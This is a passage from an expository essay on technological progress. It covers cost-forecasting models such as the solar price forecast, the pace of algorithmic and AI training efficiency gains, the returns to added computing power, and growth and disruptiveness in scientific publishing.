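y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

Every past shock remains in the sum, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

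To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in that period. The error then has two parts. Future shocks add τ·K² to the expected squared error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds τ²·K²/m. Measured in units of the estimated yearly noise, the expected squared error is

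(m−1)/(m−3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor is needed because the forecaster must estimate K from the same m changes. It is 2 when m is 5 and almost 1 when m is large. The table shows the square root of the whole expression, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead (τ) | 5 yearly changes (m = 5) | 33 yearly changes (m = 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
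| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

With a long record, the forecast error at first grows with the square root of time. Once the forecast covers a longer period than the record, uncertainty about the drift dominates and the error grows almost in proportion to time.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. They explained the difference by allowing shocks to persist, so that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. In the extended model, 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. The extended formula describes the size of past errors well, but they chose 63% to fit those same errors. Direct estimates from the individual technologies average only about 25%.

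When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology improves at a constant exponential rate. The older data would have helped less if rates had drifted a great deal. But at horizons beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This evidence is weaker because fewer technologies have long enough records, but it is consistent with the complaint that long extrapolations overshoot.

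The formula gives very different forecasts for fast- and slow-improving technologies. Transistor costs in their data fell by 39% a year, with K = 0.24. From that record, the formula predicts a fall of about 150-fold over ten years, with a 95% range of roughly 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Under the formula, the cost is almost certain to fall, though the size of the fall is very uncertain. The cost of primary aluminium fell by 2% a year, with K = 0.08, and the formula gives a 30% chance that it will be higher after ten years.

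The model does not explicitly include breaks in a trend. Farmer and Lafond note that some of their technologies had such breaks, and that the errors they measured already reflect them. Still, the formula makes a sudden stop in a fast trend look almost impossible. The cost of DRAM fell by 36% a year over the 37 years in their data. In the recent decade, the cost per byte stayed flat, and a forecaster who applied their figures at the start of that decade would have given this outcome a chance of less than 1%.

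### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar panel prices that we can now check. Panels cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year, with K = 0.15. At that rate, the price would fall to 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 12), or about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, by 2025. Their extended formula gives a 95% range from $0.05 to $1.23. Overall US prices rose by about 35% between 2013 and 2025, so the central forecast is about $0.34 in 2025 dollars.

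Actual prices in 2025 were 20% to 73% below the central forecast, depending on the panel and the market. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives average prices in Europe of $0.15 a watt for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. The solar industry's technology roadmap, as summarised by the website Human Progress, puts the price at about $0.09 at the end of 2025. The extended formula gave about a 5% chance of a price as low as $0.09.

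No single price series covers the whole period, so Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and uses a European benchmark from 2010 onward. A comparison over decades therefore mixes different kinds of panel and different markets.

Prices in 2025 also exaggerate the fall in cost. According to Dardour and colleagues, Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules close to or below cost. Module prices in Europe then rose 5% to 14% in the first quarter of 2026. By mid-year the gains since January had narrowed to single digits, according to TaiyangNews' *PV Price Index* (2026). If prices recover enough to cover costs, part of the unexpected fall will disappear.

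Wright's law would not have done better. Cumulative solar installations grew roughly twentyfold between 2013 and 2025. At the 23% learning rate estimated by Lafond and colleagues, that growth implies a price of $0.26 in 2013 dollars. Production grew more slowly than its earlier trend, but much faster than official forecasts of solar deployment had assumed. The price fell faster than either law predicted.

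Nagy and colleagues also used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity. Module prices had risen in the preceding years because materials were expensive. A random walk would have carried that rise forward, but they fitted a trend line, so their forecast immediately returned to the line. They expected electricity from home systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and electricity from industrial systems to cost about two-thirds as much, or 4 cents. According to Dardour and colleagues, the worldwide average for new large solar plants in 2020 was 6.1 cents in 2025 dollars. The forecast was a little too low, and inflation accounts for part of the gap.

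The cost of solar electricity includes much more than the module. In the countries Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters, which convert the current for the grid, made up only about 35% of the installed cost in 2025. The rest was mainly frames, cables, labour, permits and financing. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by 89% between 2010 and 2025, but it has stayed at 4.3 or 4.4 cents since 2023. Dardour and colleagues expect it to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly. The cost of one component can therefore keep falling for years after the cost of the whole product has levelled off.

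### The technologies that did not improve

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 include crude oil, gasoline, nuclear power, gas-fired power plants, gas pipelines, corn, cane sugar and gas stoves. This was reasonable for studying improving technologies, but they used each technology's full record to choose, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would improve. Their error bars therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and are probably too narrow for a new one that has done well for only a few years.

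Nuclear power and solar cells both appeared in the 1950s. Solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper, while the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Part of the increase in nuclear costs paid for safer plants, an improvement that cost per kilowatt-hour does not reflect.

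The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. Farmer and Lafond report that they and other collaborators examined more than a hundred minerals and found that the price of each had changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and power plants already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would be very difficult, and it would only halve the fuel cost. At their historical rate of decline, solar module prices halve in about seven years.

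Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably has a strong bias. Its compilers took most of their figures from published studies of cost curves, and people are more likely to publish a cost curve for a technology whose cost has fallen. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept are chemicals, in a broad sense that includes aluminium and titanium. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials for plastics.

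Some errors in the data have the opposite effect. The cost of a television set, for example, does not reflect most of the improvement, because later sets are much better. Farmer and Lafond expect that consistent units would make their forecasts more accurate.

### How unusual computing is

Among the 53 technologies that improved, costs fell by a median of about 7% a year. Costs fell by more than 15% a year for only five of them. Four of these are computer hardware or electronics, and the fifth is DNA sequencing. The table compares these five with some slower ones.

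| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve (years) | Yearly noise (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 12 | 0.09 |
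| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 | 0.05 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | 35 | 0.08 |

Technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs. Across the 53 technologies, the noise K rises by about 0.76 for each unit increase in the yearly improvement rate. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, but suggest that investors may be accepting higher risk in exchange for higher returns.

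Christopher Magee and colleagues at MIT measured performance directly, for example as information sent per dollar. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) reports improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across the fields measured this way. Performance doubles in about 22 years at the lowest rate and in just over one year at the highest.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose an explanation for why the trends are exponential and why their rates differ. In their model, inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones. Each successful combination adds to the stock of ideas, so the stock grows in proportion to its size, which is exponential growth. The possible combinations would eventually run out, but science keeps supplying new basic ideas.

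All technologies draw on this common stock, and Basnet and Magee give two reasons why some gain more from it:

- **Interactions between parts.** If changing one component disturbs many others, most new ideas fail when engineers try to use them. Machines that carry a lot of power are hard to divide into independent parts, because the parts must match one another and waste heat affects all of them. Chips process information with very little power, so designers can change one part without redesigning the rest.
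- **Scaling laws.** In some technologies, a change of size brings a large gain, as Dennard scaling did for transistors. In an older industry, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%, but a furnace cannot double in size very often.

This model would explain the rapid improvement of chips without a special law for computing, but Basnet and Magee call for more tests of its predictions.

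Most technologies have no long record of measured performance, so Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate how fast they improve. They sorted 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields, using overlaps between two classification systems. They then calculated each patent's centrality, a measure of how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Among 30 fields with measured rates of improvement, those with more central patents had improved faster. They fitted a formula to those 30 fields and applied it to all 1,757.

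The average estimated rate of improvement is 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise it. More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. The slowest include candles, handles, hammocks and clothes hangers, at about 3%. Only 201 fields, or 11%, exceed the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues use for computer chips. More than half of the 201 are in computing and communications, which account for 10% of all fields. The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the differences in rate, so a field does not improve quickly just because many people work on it.

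The estimates are least certain for the fastest fields, where the formula extrapolates far beyond the data behind it. The 20 fastest fields all involve software and have estimated rates of 142% to 229% a year, whereas the fastest of the measured fields improved by 65% a year. A rise of 0.1 in average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly doubles the estimated rate. Singh and colleagues chose this method partly because people have rarely measured software performance over long periods.

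## Software: how fast algorithms improve and what extra computing buys

Computers also do more each year because programmers find better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow. Researchers measure this progress by keeping the task fixed and comparing how much computation the old and new methods need. Halving the number of operations saves as much time as doubling the chip's speed.

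### Counting operations

In 1977 Ulf Grenander posed the problem of finding the run of consecutive entries with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. He had a method that adds up every possible run separately and takes about n³ operations. Within two years he had found a method that takes n² operations, and Michael Shamos had found one that takes n·log n, where log n is the base-2 logarithm. In 1982 Kadane found a method that takes about n.

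On a machine that performs a billion operations per second, Grenander's first method takes 32 years to process a list of a million numbers. His second takes 17 minutes, Shamos's takes 0.02 seconds and Kadane's takes 0.001 seconds. No later method can be much faster, because any method has to read the whole list.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, convert such histories into yearly rates:

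yearly improvement = (old operations / new operations)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. The list problem improved by a factor of 10¹² in five years, or about 250-fold a year. If we spread the same factor over the 44 years to 2021, it comes to 87% a year. That looks like fast exponential growth, although nothing improved after 1982.

The rate of improvement also depends on the size of the problem, n. Replacing a method that takes n² operations with one that takes n·log n cuts the work by a factor of 100 when n is a thousand, 50,000 when n is a million and 33 million when n is a billion. Averaged over 40 years, the same discovery therefore amounts to an improvement of 12%, 31% or 54% a year.

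### How many algorithms kept up with hardware

Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and sorted them into 113 families, each containing the methods for one problem. They compared progress in 110 of the families with gains in processor speed on a standard SPEC test between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
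|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on the largest problems. Some already had the best possible method, and researchers may have neglected others. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because someone had replaced a method whose number of operations grows exponentially with n. If such a method needs 2ⁿ operations, as it might, a machine that performs a billion operations per second would take about 40 trillion years to solve a problem with n = 100. A method that takes n³ operations would solve it on the same machine in a thousandth of a second. Doubling the machine's speed would only raise the n that the exponential method can handle by one.

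These counts ignore constant factors, so a method that takes 4n steps is treated the same as one that takes n. A new method could look better on paper but run more slowly. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the actual number of steps for 65% of the families, and the improvements were almost the same. They acknowledge exceptions, of which matrix multiplication is the best known.

The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so it progressed in a few jumps separated by long periods without improvement. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may be gone, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which the study doesn't count.

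In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and related optimization problems, and machine learning. In these areas, gains from better algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Improvements were mostly incremental, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years.

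Grace followed working programs, which get faster through many small changes to their code and their rules of thumb. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes that altered how running time grows with n, which excludes nearly all of those small improvements. Averaging also hides jumps. In the satisfiability competitions, the overall gain of 5–15% a year came from very uneven gains on individual problems.

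Grace warns that her sample probably exaggerates the usual pace, because people publicise the problems on which they have made progress. For example, one kind of optimization software roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, but she noticed it because it had improved so much. Measured gains in satisfiability solving were much slower in competitions, whose organisers set the contest before anyone knew the results, than in retrospective surveys, whose compilers chose the problems afterwards.

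### The Fourier transform and its proven floor

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that any algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation. Software therefore offers a rare chance to see how close a trend is to its limit, since nobody has a comparable proof for the price of a solar panel.

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples, such as points in a sound recording, and calculates how strong each frequency is. Computed directly, it takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, reuses intermediate sums across frequencies and takes about n·log n. For n = 2³⁰, or about a billion samples, that is about 36 million times fewer operations.

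For six decades nobody improved on n·log n by more than a constant factor, and many researchers thought that nobody could. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer operations. The following month it published a much larger improvement and a lower bound, as Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The new algorithms take about n·(log n)^p operations, where p can be any number above one half. OpenAI also proved that no algorithm of the same type can take fewer than a constant times n·√(log n). The proof-checking software Lean has verified both results. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can match the lower bound up to a constant factor.

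Any further speedup over the fast Fourier transform is therefore limited to a factor of about log n / √(log n), which equals √(log n). At n = 2³⁰ this is √30, or about 5.5, ignoring constants. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, and at that pace hardware would supply the same gain in about four years. Even at n = 2⁶⁰, the factor is only 7.7.

Constant factors can easily cancel a gain of this size. If the new method's constant were ten times the old one's, the new method would be slower until √(log n) reached 10, at n = 2¹⁰⁰, which is far more samples than any computer could store. The lower bound on operations applies only to linear circuits that compute the exact answer. Each step of such a circuit multiplies two available values by fixed weights and adds the results. Programs that accept an approximate answer may need fewer operations.

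Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in modern AI, followed a similar course. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations, and no method can take fewer than about n² because the answer has n² entries. Researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.376 by the late 1980s, but it was still about 2.371 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes these later gains as small and very hard to obtain. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, and seven weeks later, in November, it proved that no exact method built from ordinary arithmetic can go lower. Someone extending the trend since the late 1980s would have expected almost no change and predicted neither result.

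For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations by a factor of about three, ignoring constants. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post on the October results, reports that nobody had yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. According to Sherry and Thompson, programmers have never implemented the record-setting methods of earlier decades because their constants are so large.

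### Efficiency gains in AI training

Progress in AI algorithms is usually measured by how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed score on a test, such as accuracy in labelling images. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated in 2020 that matching the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months.

A 2024 estimate for language models, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, put progress at twice that rate. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and others analysed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 8 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was by then improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computation needed every 6 months. Amodei could see unpublished results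 but gave no calculation.

The 2024 estimate of the halving time has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, a halving time of 8 months multiplies efficiency by about 33,000, while 14 months gives a factor of 380 and 5 months gives 17 million. The range is so wide because the models of 2012 and 2023 differed greatly in size as well as in design. Nobody trained a 2012 design with a 2023 budget, so the estimate relies on a formula for how well the old design would have performed.

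In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested that step with experiments. To account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. These innovations together explained less than a factor of 10, and others that they assessed from published work explained less than another factor of 10. The combined improvement of under 100-fold over 11 years would halve the computation needed about every 20 months at best.

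Most of the missing gain came from the switch from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process many words at once. Developers began to make this switch around 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the advantage of transformers grows with the amount of computation. By extrapolating this to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Many of the other innovations helped small and large models about equally.

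The saving therefore depends on scale, just as the saving from replacing an n² algorithm with an n·log n one depends on n. A university group with a small, fixed budget saw much slower algorithmic progress than a company whose training runs grew every year. If companies stopped increasing their runs, the measured gains would probably slow, because part of the past gain came from using the transformer at ever larger sizes. Gains that don't depend on scale would continue, and a factor approaching 100 in 11 years is still considerable.

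Faster hardware may also make it possible to find better algorithms. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but can explore most of them only once computers are fast enough. It therefore predicts that algorithms for parallel hardware, which has kept improving, should advance at their old pace. The fast progress of neural networks on GPUs fits this prediction. The slowdown that Sherry and Thompson found among exact algorithms began in the 1980s, about two decades before serial hardware slowed, so it must have had some other cause.

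Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated how much computing contributes to AI research compared with people. They used a standard economic formula:

output = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant. They took the exponent of 0.2 from the share of research organisations' income that does not go to wages, instead of choosing it to fit the history of AI. With that exponent, computing power that doubles every 2 years would, on its own, double output only every 10 years.

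The number of AI papers and patents has indeed doubled about every 10 years. Machine-learning test results have improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on a scale that Douglas and Verstyuk built. They suggest that the formula underestimates this improvement partly because it assumes that AI receives a constant share of all computing. NVIDIA's revenue, a rough indicator of that share, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

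### What more computing buys

Even with a fixed algorithm, a faster computer can give a better answer as well as a quicker one. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. In each, performance improved by a roughly constant amount every time computing power grew tenfold.

| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Years per tenfold increase | Gain per tenfold increase |
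|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 7.1 | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 95% | 3.4 | 246 Elo points |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 51% | 5.6 | Error smaller by 0.33°F |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | 4.3 | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points |
| Protein folding | 145% | 2.6 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale |

Chess and weather forecasting show why the computing needed rises so steeply. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and if each player has 10 options at every turn, four turns lead to 10,000 positions and six turns to a million. Every further turn takes ten times as much computing. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. Between 1979 and 2016 the main European forecasting centre cut the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres to 9. At eight times the computing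 per halving, that change alone takes about 13,000 times as much.

The evidence is much weaker for two of the five fields, protein folding and oil, and their figures are rough guides at best. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, Thompson and colleagues could extract the computing power for only five, and the yearly growth rate for that field is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For oil, they planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. They estimated that BP's success rate at a given level of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Computing power growing at 70% a year adds only about 10 points a year, so BP's success rate should have been falling by several points a year.

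The weather record is the cleanest of the five. The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Computing power growing at 51% a year increases tenfold every 5.6 years, or about eight times over those 45 years. At 0.33°F per tenfold increase, the error would fall by about 2.7°F, close to the actual 2.8°F. Halving the error thus took roughly a hundred million times as much computing power. If the relationship holds, removing one more degree will take about a thousand times as much again, or 17 years of growth at the same rate.

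If the result improves by b for each tenfold increase in computing power C, then

Y = a + b·log₁₀ C

When C grows exponentially, log₁₀ C grows by the same amount every year, so Y rises in a straight line. Forecasts have improved steadily while computing power has grown exponentially, so using the growth in computing power to measure progress in forecasting would greatly exaggerate how fast forecasts have improved.

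Chess complicates this because Elo ratings are a logarithmic scale. Tenfold more computing adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 4. The odds therefore grow roughly as computing power to the power 0.6, so exponential growth in computing has produced slower exponential growth in the odds. Thompson and colleagues contrast their results with the power laws that economists usually assume, but for chess the contrast depends on the choice of scale. Temperature in degrees is not a logarithmic scale, so the diminishing returns in weather forecasting are harder to attribute to that choice.

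Thompson and colleagues report that computing explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, 49% in Go and 94% in three-day weather forecasts. These figures measure correlation, not how much of the progress computing caused. Algorithms improved over the same decades as machines, so the figures include much of what better algorithms contributed. The problem is worse in chess, where computing is measured by the number of positions a program examines per second, which also rises when programmers write faster code.

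Grace attributed about half of the progress in computer chess to hardware, though her data were noisy. Tests that run new software on old machines also suggest that algorithms played a large role. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. To beat him a few years later, IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second. Weather services run controlled tests, for example by giving a model twice its usual computing time. These tests show that extra computing improves forecasts, but not how much of the historical gain came from computing and how much from algorithms.

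The computing power in the table grew partly because organisations spent more on it, as AI companies now do. The cost of the machines used for chess peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell, because hardware was getting cheap enough for chess programs to keep improving on less expensive machines. A weather service whose software runs on ordinary processors cannot now rely on falling prices in the same way, because the cost per computation of those processors has recently taken about eight years to halve. On a fixed budget, its computing power would grow by about 9% a year and its three-day error would shrink by 0.012°F a year, a fifth of the historical pace. To match the historical pace, it would have to double its budget about every two years.

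## Scientific output and the research effort behind it

Weather services needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving their forecasts at a steady pace. Science as a whole may work similarly. The number of scientific papers has grown roughly exponentially for three centuries, but so has the number of people writing them, and the number of papers is at best a crude measure of how much scientists discover.

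### Price's law and the growth in papers

In 1951 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted the papers published on one topic in algebra. The total had grown exponentially from a single paper in 1760 until 1880, doubling about every 12 years. Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price later found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Price called this a "fundamental law" in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

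Price did not expect his law to hold for much longer. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he noted that science had grown by five powers of ten and could not grow by another two, because there would then be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at his rate, so he put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. He expected the exponential to be the early part of an S-curve.

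Sixty years later, scientific output is still growing. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, call this growth "explosive" and contrast it with the limits Price predicted. The exact rate depends on what researchers count.

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, measured the growth of scientific output in two ways. They first counted the 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a large index of scientific literature, and found that the number published each year grew by 2.96% annually. To cover earlier years, they counted the 756 million references in those publications by the year the cited work appeared. They then fitted a series of exponentials to these reference counts, using the data to estimate both the growth rates and when they changed.

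Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases, the oldest starting in 1665, to measure the total number of papers ever published. In a model with a single growth rate for the whole period, the total grew by 4.10% a year and doubled every 17.3 years. A model with several rates fitted much better.

| What they counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
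|---|---|---|---|
| Cited works, by year of publication | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 156 |
| | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 30 |
| | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 9 |
| Total papers in four databases | 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| | 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |
| Papers per year in the Web of Science | 1980–2012 | 2.96% | 23.7 |

Estimates for recent decades are about 3%, 5% and 8% a year, which would multiply the literature by about 4, 12 and 50 over fifty years. The 8% estimate is probably too high because it is based on a count of references, which misses many early papers because scientists seldom cite old work. The 3% estimate covers only one selective index, which has itself grown partly by adding journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study that found a 34% increase in the index's articles between 2000 and 2008, of which only 17% was growth in science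 and the rest came from wider coverage.

Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's prediction by fitting one logistic curve to the whole period. A single exponential fitted better for all papers together and for the life sciences, while the logistic curve fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. Exponentials with changing rates fitted much better than either. The test is weak evidence on whether growth has slowed recently, because a running total responds slowly to changes in yearly output. If the total is growing by 5% a year and yearly output then stops growing, the total still grows by an average of about 4% a year over the next decade.

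Bornmann and colleagues think the number of papers grew mainly because the number of researchers did. They cite Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who in 2016 examined the careers of more than 40,000 scientists and found that papers per scientist had not risen in a century, and had mostly fallen, when credit for each paper was divided among its co-authors. The growth in papers therefore largely reflects growth in the resources that go into science. In Britain, those resources have had to grow faster than the economy, an imbalance that worried Price. Since the late eighteenth century, the number of British papers has grown by 4.97% a year and the country's economic output by 3.05%. The second figure includes inflation, so the real gap is wider.

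### What AI writing tools did to the count

Paper counts have always been a crude measure of scientific output, because scientists can split one result into several short papers. Since 2023, language models have also made papers much easier to write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts, such as "delves", and estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

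In December 2025 Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* on about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author had started writing with a language model. After starting, these authors posted about a third more papers than similar authors in physics, mathematics and computing, and over half more in biology and the social sciences. At its growth rate since 1952, the scientific literature takes about six years to grow by a third.

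The extra papers may include some extra research, since scientists who spend less time writing have more time for experiments. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that while complex prose used to go with a better chance of journal publication, it went with a worse chance in papers written with AI. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not passed peer review, because it was receiving too many, many of them written with AI. A jump in the number of papers in 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence that science has sped up.

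### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure how much papers change their fields, rather than how many there are. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which *Nature* published in 2023, they applied the CD index, or disruption index, to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The index is based on the idea that a breakthrough makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite the breakthrough and stop citing the earlier work.

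The index uses the publications of the five years after a paper appears. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. As *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) sets out, the index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

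The CD index runs from −1, for a paper that is always cited together with its sources, to 1, for a paper that later work cites instead of its sources. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's widely cited 1965 paper, which extended existing theory to make quantum calculations practical, scores −0.22.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by 100%, to zero, in the physical sciences. The average score of patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. Most of the decline came before 1970 for papers and before 1990 for patents. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew, which lowered the average.

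The index gives its top score of 1 to any paper that has at least one citation but no recorded references, because B and R are both zero when there are no references for later papers to cite. If databases lost the reference lists of many old papers, the early averages would be too high and the decline would look steeper than it was. Vincent Holst and colleagues made this argument in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They opened 100 papers that their database listed as having no references, and 93 of them did have some. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of citations and references the same, and the average index still fell over time.

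Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that Holst and colleagues had used a poor database. About 20% of the part they could check was not research. It included editorials, obituaries and book reviews, and a search of titles found 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Such items rarely cite anything, and their share of the sample fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which would itself produce a decline in measured disruptiveness. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues opened, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the source of the original study's papers, and 45 of those had their references correctly recorded there.

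Park and colleagues pointed out that shuffling the data leaves R almost unchanged, so the real and shuffled averages are bound to move together. When they used a version of the index without R, disruptiveness fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data.

They also repeated their analysis with the adjustment for missing references that Holst and colleagues had proposed, and still found a decline, which counters the claim that the whole decline is an artefact. The predicted score of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. But the original averages started at roughly 0.35 to 0.5 and ended near zero, so the adjusted fall is only about a fifth of the original. Most of the original fall seems to come from papers without references and from changes in how scientists cite, such as longer reference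 lists, which make it more likely that a later paper shares a source with an earlier one.

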